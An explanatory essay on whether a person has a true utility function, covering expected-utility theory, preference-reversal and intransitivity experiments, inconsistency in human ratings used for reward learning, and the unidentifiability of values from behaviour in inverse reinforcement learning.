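# Is there a true utility function behind a person's values?

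## What is a "true" utility function supposed to be?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that an agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected number. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe what people want, and machine-learning researchers fit them to human judgements to train AI systems. People in all these fields often speak as if the function existed before anyone measured it. On this view, a person's choices, survey answers and self-knowledge are imperfect measurements of a single true utility function, and better methods would measure it more accurately. Philosophers disagree about whether such a function exists.

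Suppose a nurse spends eight years working towards the job of ward manager. She tells her friends she wants it, turns down other posts for it, and is pleased when she gets it. Within a year she asks for her old job back, because she misses the patients and dislikes dealing with rosters and budgets. She now says she never really wanted to be a manager. People often say such things, and most listeners would think she had discovered something about herself, which raises the question of what she had been wrong about.

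She may have been wrong about the job. If she imagined that a manager spends most of the day with patients, her mistake was about hospitals and not necessarily about what she wanted. She may have been wrong about herself, if she ranked bedside work higher all along and the status of the other job kept her from noticing. Or perhaps she made no mistake, because she did want the job and a year of doing it changed her. She may also have had no settled attitude to a life she had never tried, in which case her remark is closer to a decision about how to tell the story. The remark means what it appears to mean only if she misjudged a ranking she already had, and she could have behaved the same way over the eight years in all of these cases.

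### Preferences, and the numbers that represent them

The formal theory starts from preference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), to prefer A to B is to take A to be more desirable or more worth choosing, so a preference always compares at least two things. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition treat preferences as a summary of how someone chooses or is disposed to choose, while most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. If the nurse's preferences simply are her choices, she preferred management when she took the job and the bedside when she asked to go back, and she can't have been wrong either time. A true utility function would therefore have to describe something behind her choices.

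If a ranking of finitely many outcomes is complete and has no cycles, anyone can assign higher numbers to the outcomes ranked higher. For decisions under risk, though, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers must be meaningful, not just their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She scores getting wet at 0, staying dry with the umbrella at 5, and staying dry without it at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected score of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If she scores the same outcomes at 2, 4 and 8, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected score, 4.4 to 4.

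Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used gambles to give them a meaning. Suppose that the nurse, before her promotion, ranks leaving the hospital as worst, staying at the bedside in the middle and managing the ward as best. We can set the worst at 0 and the best at 1. She then chooses between the bedside job for certain and a gamble that makes her manager with some probability and otherwise leaves her without a job at the hospital. She takes the gamble when the probability is close to 1 and keeps the bedside job when it is close to 0. If she is indifferent at 70%, the bedside job has the same utility as the gamble's expected utility, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

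The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we assign 20 to the worst outcome and 120 to the best, the bedside job gets 90, which is still seven tenths of the way up, and the ranking of gambles does not change. The numbers do not show whether she thinks managing a ward is wonderful or only the least bad of her options, and we cannot use them to compare her 1 with anyone else's.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved exactly which preferences allow this treatment. A lottery, in their sense, is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and the theorem rests on four axioms about how an agent ranks lotteries:

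- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B, she likes C at least as well as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as well as A, she still does when both come mixed with the same chance of the same third thing.

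An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she ranks lotteries by their expected u. That function is unique up to positive linear transformation, meaning that any other function whose expected value gives the same ranking equals a·u + b for some constants a > 0 and b. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way.

The proof builds the function much as the nurse's 0.7 was found. Continuity guarantees that, for each outcome, some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is just as good as having that outcome for sure. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to one overall chance of the best outcome against the worst. The agent prefers the lottery with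 the larger chance. The utilities are therefore a way of recording preferences the agent already has.

Each axiom has critics, even as an ideal. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone who will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up where she started with less money. Continuity looks wrong when the bad outcome is death and the good one is ten dollars, since many people would refuse that gamble at any odds. But the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

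Completeness matters most for this question. It is not at all obvious that a person must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. If preferences are choices, hers will be complete because she will have to pick something, but if they are judgements, she may not have made one in this case. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not require her to, and most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that she could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other rules.

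The theorem assumes that a person's preferences are consistent. It does not show that anyone's are, and experiments often find that people's preferences are inconsistent.

### Having a utility function and being describable by one

Even if the nurse's preferences passed every test, that would not show that her brain holds a table of utilities which she looks up when choosing. A soap film, for example, settles into a shape of least area for its frame without containing a list of areas.

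*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls the step from "can be represented as having a utility function" to "really has one" the Reality Condition. Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg have pointed out that this step needs an argument. An agent who can be described as maximising expected utility can also be described in other ways, including one on which her degrees of belief break the laws of probability and she does not maximise expected utility. The argument therefore has to give a reason to favour the first description.

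Defenders can reply by stipulating that having a utility function just means having the corresponding preferences, but they must still explain why this representation is more illuminating than its rivals. They can offer utility as a more precise scientific substitute for the everyday idea of desire, though Meacham and Weisberg think it is a poor one. Zynda suggested, about degrees of belief, that facts independent of a person's preferences narrow down the acceptable representations, but anyone who takes this approach has to say what those facts are. Defenders can also argue that if someone's preferences fit the expected-utility pattern, the most likely explanation is that the pattern captures her actual beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* favours this appeal to the best explanation.

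That last reply has some force, but only to the extent that the fit is good. A good fit needs some explanation, but it doesn't establish which explanation is right, as the soap film example shows.

The stipulative reply is safe, but a function that merely summarises the nurse's preferences cannot show that those preferences were a mistake, which is what people wanted from the word "true". Her true utility function could show this only if her stated and acted-on preferences could fail to match it, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not provide such a function. They claimed little about the nature of utility, and wrote that they had practically defined it as the thing for which calculating expected values is legitimate.

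### The function that reward learning assumes

Machine-learning researchers need numerical objectives to train AI systems. Reward learning infers such an objective from human choices, ratings or demonstrations. The inferred function, usually called a reward function, scores what an AI system does, and training pushes the system towards higher scores.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this could work at scale. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them a written goal. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and marked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to assign rewards that predicted these judgements, while the program trained on the network's current reward estimates. With about an hour of human feedback, they could teach behaviours that had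 no obvious formula, such as a backflip.

To get from judgements to numbers they used a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Writing u(a) and u(b) for the utilities of two options, the chance that the person picks a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))))

If two options have equal utility, the person picks each half the time. With a gap of 1.1, the probability of picking the higher-utility option is 1 / (1 + 0.33), or about 75%, and with a gap of 2.2 it is about 90%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. In this model, a person's utilities are fixed, and their choices reflect those utilities with some random error. The model can be tested, because it predicts that someone who picks a over b three times in four, and b over c three times in four, will pick a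 over c nine times in ten.

Only the difference u(a) − u(b) appears in the formula, so adding a constant to every utility changes nothing. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives an example where keeping a low-mileage engine has a reward of 1.0 and replacing it has a reward of −0.5. He recovers rewards of about 0.24 and −1.26, which are both wrong but differ by exactly 1.5, as the true rewards do.

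Doubling every utility in the Bradley-Terry model, however, does change its predictions, turning a 75% preference into a 90% one. The model's scale comes from how reliably a person chooses, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from the gambles she would accept, and the two need not agree. If someone takes ten dollars over nine every time, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinitely large utility gap between them, yet she would hardly risk her savings for the extra dollar. Treating both methods as approximations of one true function therefore requires a further explanation of how they are connected.

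In all this, u is a latent variable, which researchers posit and fit to explain observations but never observe. Christiano and colleagues write that one can interpret the fitted reward as a predictor of preferences *if* one views it as a latent factor behind the judgements. Later papers are often less guarded. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) refers to a "latent true reward function representing human preferences", and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) refers to a "ground-truth reward function", with the word "unobservable" in brackets before it.

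Other works are more explicit about the status of the claim. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a numbered assumption that a reward function satisfying the formula exists, then lists ways the assumption fails, such as when people's preferences are circular. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects to the "strong assumption" that a single reward determines human preference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the model as a useful approximation that often works well. This modest claim is defensible, because a model can be useful for training even if its latent variable isn't real.

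Researchers may talk so readily about a "true reward" partly because many of their experiments have one. On the benchmark tasks, Christiano and colleagues could replace the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score, because somebody had already written a scoring rule. They could then check the trained agent against that rule. They had no such rule for the backflip, so the only test was whether people watching the result thought it looked right. The nurse's values, like the backflip, have no scoring rule to check against.

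Fitting a utility function to a person's choices also doesn't show that she had one. Suppose she picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each three times in four. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal for all three, so the model describes her as indifferent even though she has a clear preference within each pair. Christiano and colleagues also let contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare, then left those pairs out of the data. This is sensible engineering, but it removes evidence against completeness from the data, and the fitted function still ranks clips that the person declined to compare.

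### Existence, uniqueness and access

Arguments about true utility functions tend to mix up three questions. The first is whether a target exists, meaning that something about the person makes some utility functions right for her and others wrong. The second is whether the target is unique, meaning that only one function is right, apart from shifting and rescaling. The third is whether anyone, including the person herself, can find it.

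Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. One could believe that the nurse has exactly one true utility function and that neither she nor anyone else will ever learn it. One could also accept that there are facts about what she values but deny that they add up to one function. Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that describing a person's psychology takes three rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest widened by sympathy for others, and one for commitments, which may require her to act against even her wider self-interest. The nurse might rank management first on one of these and last on another. All three rankings could be real without any of them being the single true ranking of her options.

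Whether we could learn a person's utility function from some kind of data is a question of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it, apart from harmless rescaling. Showing that a utility function isn't identifiable from one kind of data doesn't settle whether another kind would be enough, or whether a true utility function exists.

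Two terms help keep uniqueness and access separate. Underdetermination means the evidence doesn't single out an answer, though there may be one. For example, no record survives of how many coins a merchant had in his purse on some morning in 1350, but the purse held a definite number. Indeterminacy means there is no single answer. If each cloud in a sky trails off into the next, there is no definite number of clouds, and a sharper photograph would not help.

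The nurse's gamble shows how hard it can be to tell a hidden utility from incomplete preferences. Suppose she takes the gamble whenever her chance of becoming manager is above 80%, refuses whenever it is below 60%, and in between answers differently from day to day. Any utility for the bedside job between 0.6 and 0.8 fits her firm answers. Perhaps the true figure is 0.7 and she has trouble judging it, or perhaps there is no exact figure because her preferences are incomplete in that range. A model that treats her wavering as noise around a fixed point may well return something near 0.7 in both cases. Asking her a thousand more times would make the estimate more precise either way, but it would bring the estimate closer to her true utility only if she has one.

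This is harder for values than for coins in a purse because the person is both the thing under study and one of the instruments. The process is circular, since people consult their values to find out what their values are. The nurse decides whether her ambition was "really her" by asking what matters to her. There is also a regress. If her true values are those she would endorse on reflection, that reflection uses standards, and one can ask whether she would endorse those too. A further difficulty is self-modification, in which an agent changes its own values, either directly or by choosing experiences that will change them. If the nurse had taken the job partly in the hope of growing to like it, it would be unclear whether the earlier or the later woman is the authority.

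Philosophers have taken three main positions on what values are, and each implies a different interpretation of the nurse's remark. If people discover their values, she learned something that had been true for eight years. If people construct their values by choosing and living with the results, then before the promotion she had at most the raw material for a ranking, so there was no ranking yet for her to be wrong about. The third position is that a person's values are what a good interpreter would attribute to her to make the best overall sense of what she says and does. On that view, her remark is one more thing to interpret, and if two interpretations make equally good sense of her whole life, no further fact settles which is right about her values.

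## Do people have stable preferences to begin with?

If the nurse had a ranking of jobs all along, two equivalent ways of asking about it should get the same answer, apart from slips. Psychologists and economists have tested this for decades, mostly with small bets, household goods and political opinions. Many people give conflicting answers, and the conflicts often follow a pattern that slips wouldn't produce.

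### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, people saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payout of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. Someone with a utility function should put the higher price on the bet she chose, since both answers depend on the same utilities.

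In the first experiment, 173 male students considered pairs of bets for imaginary money. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and 127 of them (73%) then put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet was rare, and 83% of the students never did it. Indifference doesn't explain the common reversal, because the students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and they felt as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the others.

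In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay to play each bet, rather than the price at which they would sell it. This made the predicted reversals less common, but 46 of 66 students still made them at a higher rate than the opposite kind. In the third and most careful experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings, answered every question three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Six of them reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so some of the time.

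Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether random error could explain the results. Suppose a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. A reversal then appears whenever she makes exactly one mistake. Under this model, the observed mix of answers determines p(1 − p), which can never exceed 0.25. But the calculated value was 0.295 in the first experiment and above 0.25 in the other two. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the answers.

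Their explanation was that people do different things in the two tasks. To price a bet, they start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually not far enough for a long shot. To choose between two bets, they can compare them feature by feature, and the prize has no special role. In the second experiment, the size of the possible losses predicted only people's choices, while the size of the prizes predicted only the prices they set.

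Economists had reason to resist this. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) wrote that the findings, taken at face value, suggest that no optimisation of any sort lies behind even the simplest human choices. They designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but the reversals persisted despite their changes of method (Collins and James, 2015). If anything, real payments seemed to strengthen the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic also took their bets to a Las Vegas casino, and in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* they reported the same pattern among its patrons.

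### Choosing in circles

Preference reversals are conflicts between two methods of asking people what they prefer. A person who chose A over B, B over C, and C over A under a single method would be a more direct problem for utility functions, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed bets to tempt people into circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The five bets ran in equal steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. He displayed the chances as sectors of a wheel, so neighbouring bets looked about equally likely to win. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will take the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, but will take the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series, where the difference in probability is obvious.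 Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most inclined to choose this way, and showed them each pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed circular preferences.

Or at least their majority choices went in circles, and that turns out to be a weaker finding. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was still lacking. Suppose a person's ranking varies from moment to moment, and she spends a third of her time with each of these orders:

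- a, then b, then c
- b, then c, then a
- c, then a, then b

Suppose a person's ranking of three options changes from one occasion to the next, and she is equally likely to rank them a-b-c, b-c-a or c-a-b, from best to worst. She will pick a over b, b over c, and c over a two times in three each. Her majority choices form a circle, although she never had a circular preference. Changing rankings can explain such a circle only if the three frequencies add up to no more than 2, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three comparisons. If she made each choice three times in four, the total would be 2.25, and no mixture of consistent rankings could produce it.

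Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and later experiments with tests of this kind, and concluded that people's choices fit preferences that vary but are transitive at any moment. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had noted a related problem, that Tversky's analysis didn't allow each participant a different true preference order. Birnbaum (2010) then found that few people's choices fit any rule of the type Tversky proposed. The argument continues, and *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations for the violations.

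So truly circular preferences are probably less common than Tversky's paper led people to think. But Regenwetter and colleagues keep preferences transitive by dropping the assumption that they are stable, and a person who switches among three preference orders has no single order for a utility function to represent. Someone who believes in a true utility function would also have to claim that one order is the person's own and the variation around it is noise.

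### Arbitrary prices and missing opinions

People's answers can also be orderly even when they depend on something arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines.

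They found the same combination when they paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. People who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for more than people who had first considered 10 cents, and both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. A researcher who saw only one participant's answers would find a sensible relation between price and duration, with no sign that an arbitrary number had set the level. The size of the effect is in doubt, though, because Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a much weaker effect (*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, 2014).

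The students seem to have already had a ranking of the wines, but not dollar values for them. A utility function needs both, because it has to specify how much of one good is worth giving up for another.

On political questions, people may not even have a ranking of the options. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, their answers at one interview barely predicted their answers at the next. Answers to a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business were about as weakly related over two years as over four. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further in four years. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and the rest were answering more or less at random. Researchers call an answer from someone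 who has no opinion a non-attitude.

Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the unstable answers on vague questions instead. If a person with a fixed opinion is asked a vague question, her answers will vary around that opinion, but they will differ no more after four years than after two. Once Achen corrected for this kind of error, people's opinions looked far more stable. The pattern Converse noticed fits both accounts, so it can't show by itself whether people lacked opinions or the questions were bad.

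### Constructed or discovered

Drawing on this research, Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people put together an answer when asked what they prefer, rather than reporting it from a complete ranking they already have. In his view, they use whatever considerations the question brings to mind, so a different question can produce a different preference.

The statistician Gelman similarly writes on his blog that preferences don't in general exist until you ask people for them. One of his readers objected that a person can have a utility function without being aware of it, as long as it settles which option she would prefer once she compares them. That seems right unless equally good ways of working out her preference disagree. Every correct way of multiplying 17 by 24 gives 408, so the answer is settled even for someone who has never worked it out. But choosing between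 two bets and pricing them give different answers about which one a person prefers.

Plott later argued that people's answers stop conflicting once they know what they are doing. In 1996 he set out the "discovered preference hypothesis", which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them, and that a first answer in an unfamiliar task is often little more than an impulse.

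The best support for Plott's view comes from repeated markets. James Cox and Grether reported in 1996 that they had reduced preference reversals by using auctions in which people priced bets over several rounds. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews after their experiment also support his view a little, since most of the students they interviewed changed their answers once their inconsistencies were explained.

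In support of Slovic, payment alone didn't eliminate reversals, and casino patrons still showed them despite their experience of gambling. Plott could answer that casinos give people practice at placing bets but hardly any at pricing them. He could reply similarly about the roulette experiment, where the students had practice rounds but didn't play the bets that counted until they had finished answering. These replies are fair, but they narrow his claim, because they imply that practice at one task doesn't reveal preferences that people can use in another.

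A more serious difficulty is that agreement after practice may instead arise because traders see the market price after each round and move towards it. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) called this "shaping" in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* and found some evidence for it. If they are right, repeated trading can give people a stable preference that they didn't have before.

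Plott's account is therefore most plausible for choices people make often, with quick and clear results, such as which coffee to buy. The nurse had no such practice, because she could try being a ward manager only once, over a year, and the job might change her in the meantime. Slovic has the better evidence for choices like hers, although a lack of practice doesn't prove that there was no preference to discover.

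### Ratings collected to train AI systems

Reward learning depends on people answering questions they have often never considered before. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who train language models on human ratings should check whether those ratings express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They sort ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude comes from someone with no preference on the matter. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
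- A constructed preference depends on which consideration is on the person's mind. Someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a lapse of attention. One person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's question.
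- A genuine preference reflects what the person cares about, though it may not be fully formed.

Their first test used PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. In 683 pairs, one person had scored nearly identical material twice, and in 136 of these (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer, so some of the score gaps in the other pairs may reflect real differences between the answers. In 44 of the 65, the same model had also produced both answers. They classified these 44 by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference.

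The classification is weak evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues called a rating a non-attitude largely because they could see no plausible reason to care about its content, so all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like predictably ended up in that group. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethics or politics, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical from outside. They also selected only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't show how common these are in the whole dataset.

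The second test used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which studies disagreement between people. In it, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 for a question about the weather to 100 for one about trafficking children. Li and colleagues treat disagreement as information about people's differing values. Ghafouri and colleagues used the same data to test whether each person rated consistently. No one had rated the same prompt twice, so they looked for similar prompts and found seven usable pairs.

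The researchers judged that three of these pairs made the same request in different words. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was plainly worse, but people rated it as less harmful by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

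One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, which could be due to wording or to many people seeing a real difference between them. Even if we accept all of the researcher's judgements, most people gave similar answers to equivalent prompts, which is evidence that they don't mostly invent ratings on the spot. But some people's answers did differ, so the results also count against the view that such invention is negligible.

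The paper compares how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. It then splits the raters at the median. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points, but the second figure is the gap between the two halves. With groups of equal size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

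The 18.6% also needs correcting. The labels came from repeated draws of five raters, with a prompt labelled harmful if most of the five put it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The published figure appears to be the sum of the two, so filtering out the inconsistent raters accounts for 11.3%, which is still about one prompt in nine.

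Those raters may not really be inconsistent. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to terrible, so a careful person should give varied ratings to the prompts about self-harm. Someone who rates nearly all of those prompts close to 100 will look both very consistent and very strict. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity, which Li and colleagues read as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive.

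Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would produce better AI systems, and that a person can consistently answer a different question from the one intended, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative." They argue that better statistical models of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because such models would still treat a missing preference as a weak one. This seems to be their strongest point, and it doesn't depend on the disputed percentages.

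### Repairing a circle

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to get people to resolve conflicts among their preferences, which might be expected to reveal the true preferences underneath. In a transcript they released, a student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times, yet his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. They could have sold him the long shot for 550, swapped it for the safe bet he liked better, and bought that back for 400. He would have had 150 fewer points and no bet, and they could have repeated the same trades.

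Of the 11 students interviewed about such reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more did so after hearing about this money pump. The other two kept their original answers, insisting that these reflected their true feelings. A student who gave way could stop the pump by lowering his price for the long shot, raising his price for the safe bet, or deciding that he would rather play the long shot after all.

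The problem is easiest to see with a circle. Suppose a woman prefers living in New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. No utility function fits all three preferences, but she can make the set consistent by giving up any one of them:

| She gives up | Her order becomes |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
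| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

Each repair puts a different city first. Asking for the smallest change doesn't help, because each of these three orders reverses one of her preferences and the other three possible orders reverse two. She could also rank all three cities equally, which would be consistent but would give up all her preferences.

She might drop whichever preference is weakest. If she would pay $500 a month to live in New York rather than San Francisco, but only $50 to live in Los Angeles rather than New York, it seems reasonable to give up the second preference before the first. But besides consistency, this requires a way to measure strength and a reason to keep the stronger preferences. If she measures strength in dollars, she is relying on prices again, and those may not match her choices.

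She could also look at her reasons. Perhaps she was thinking about theatres when she put New York ahead of San Francisco, about living without a car when she put San Francisco ahead of Los Angeles, and about the weather when she put Los Angeles ahead of New York. She then has to decide how much theatres, cars and weather matter compared with one another. If she already had a settled view about that and failed to apply it, only one of the three repairs is correct. If she didn't, she is settling the question for the first time. Another woman with the same three preferences could settle it differently and move to Los Angeles, and neither would be inconsistent.

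## Could a complete record of behaviour reveal what someone values?

Suppose the woman who was choosing between cities settles on Los Angeles and never contradicts herself again. Suppose also that researchers could record everything she does and everything she would do in any other situation, including what she would say if they asked. Even then, they couldn't work out her values from the record alone, because any set of values would fit it unless they assumed something about how she gets from wanting to acting.

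### Watching a mouse in a maze

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour, usually by assuming that the agent acts optimally. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much behaviour can reveal when that assumption is true. Suppose a mouse turns left in a maze with cheese and water both on the left. It might want either one, an uncertainty Amin and Singh call experimental ambiguity. A researcher can learn which by moving the water to the right and watching again. Amin and Singh proved that if the researcher can redesign the environment at will, a small number of well-chosen environments removes this ambiguity completely.

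Some ambiguity remains after every experiment. As with utilities, shifting or rescaling all the rewards doesn't change behaviour, so a mouse with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places in the maze behaves exactly as it would with 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A mouse that finds every place equally rewarding has no reason to prefer any route, so it might happen to behave like a mouse that loves cheese. Amin and Singh call both cases representational ambiguity and don't require a learner to resolve it.

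So if the mouse cares about anything and always does what is best by its own rewards, its behaviour can reveal those rewards as fully as anyone could need. But people often don't do what is best by their own values, and this creates an ambiguity that redesigning the maze doesn't remove.

### Coffee or tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p is the process that turns what she wants into what she does, including all her biases and lapses. Her policy π is the complete record, which specifies what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function together fit the record if

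p(R) = π

Researchers can observe only π, and they have to infer both p and R from it.

Take a man who always picks coffee over tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Picks whatever has the lowest reward | 0 | 1 | Coffee |
| Picks coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Coffee |

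In the first row he likes coffee and chooses it. In the second he likes tea but perversely chooses against his preference every time, and in the third he has no preference and takes coffee. Watching him choose ten thousand more times won't show which row is right, because all three explanations predict coffee every time. Asking him won't help either if we treat his answer only as another action, because a perverse planner who likes tea would also say "I like coffee".

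The theorem generalises this. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. The record therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. These reward functions can differ in more than their units, since swapping the rewards for coffee and tea reverses the man's preference.

An assistant that has to act on the man's values could therefore do badly. Its regret is the most reward it could have earned him minus the reward it does earn him. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

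Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the assistant serves one drink. If it serves coffee to someone who values coffee at −1 and tea at 1, its regret is 2, the maximum possible. If it tosses a coin to choose, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. This bound assumes that every reward function in the range is still possible. It is a worst-case bound and doesn't mean that the assistant will do badly with any actual person.

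### Would the simplest explanation be right?

The obvious response is to prefer the simpler explanation. The idea that a man wants tea but always thwarts himself seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach using Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure that defines an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

By this measure, a perverse explanation of someone's behaviour is almost as simple as a sensible one. If we put a minus sign in front of any sensible reward function and have its planner reverse the sign again before using it, the program is only slightly longer and produces the same behaviour from the opposite values.

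Other absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function produces the person's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. A few more lines turn that program into an explanation. One way is to use it as a planner that ignores its reward function, which is left blank. Another is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This second explanation implies that the person is perfectly rational and has never made a mistake.

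These results depend on the programming language, because someone could rig a language so that the sensible explanation is written as the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which steps like reversing a sign or running a planner take only short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

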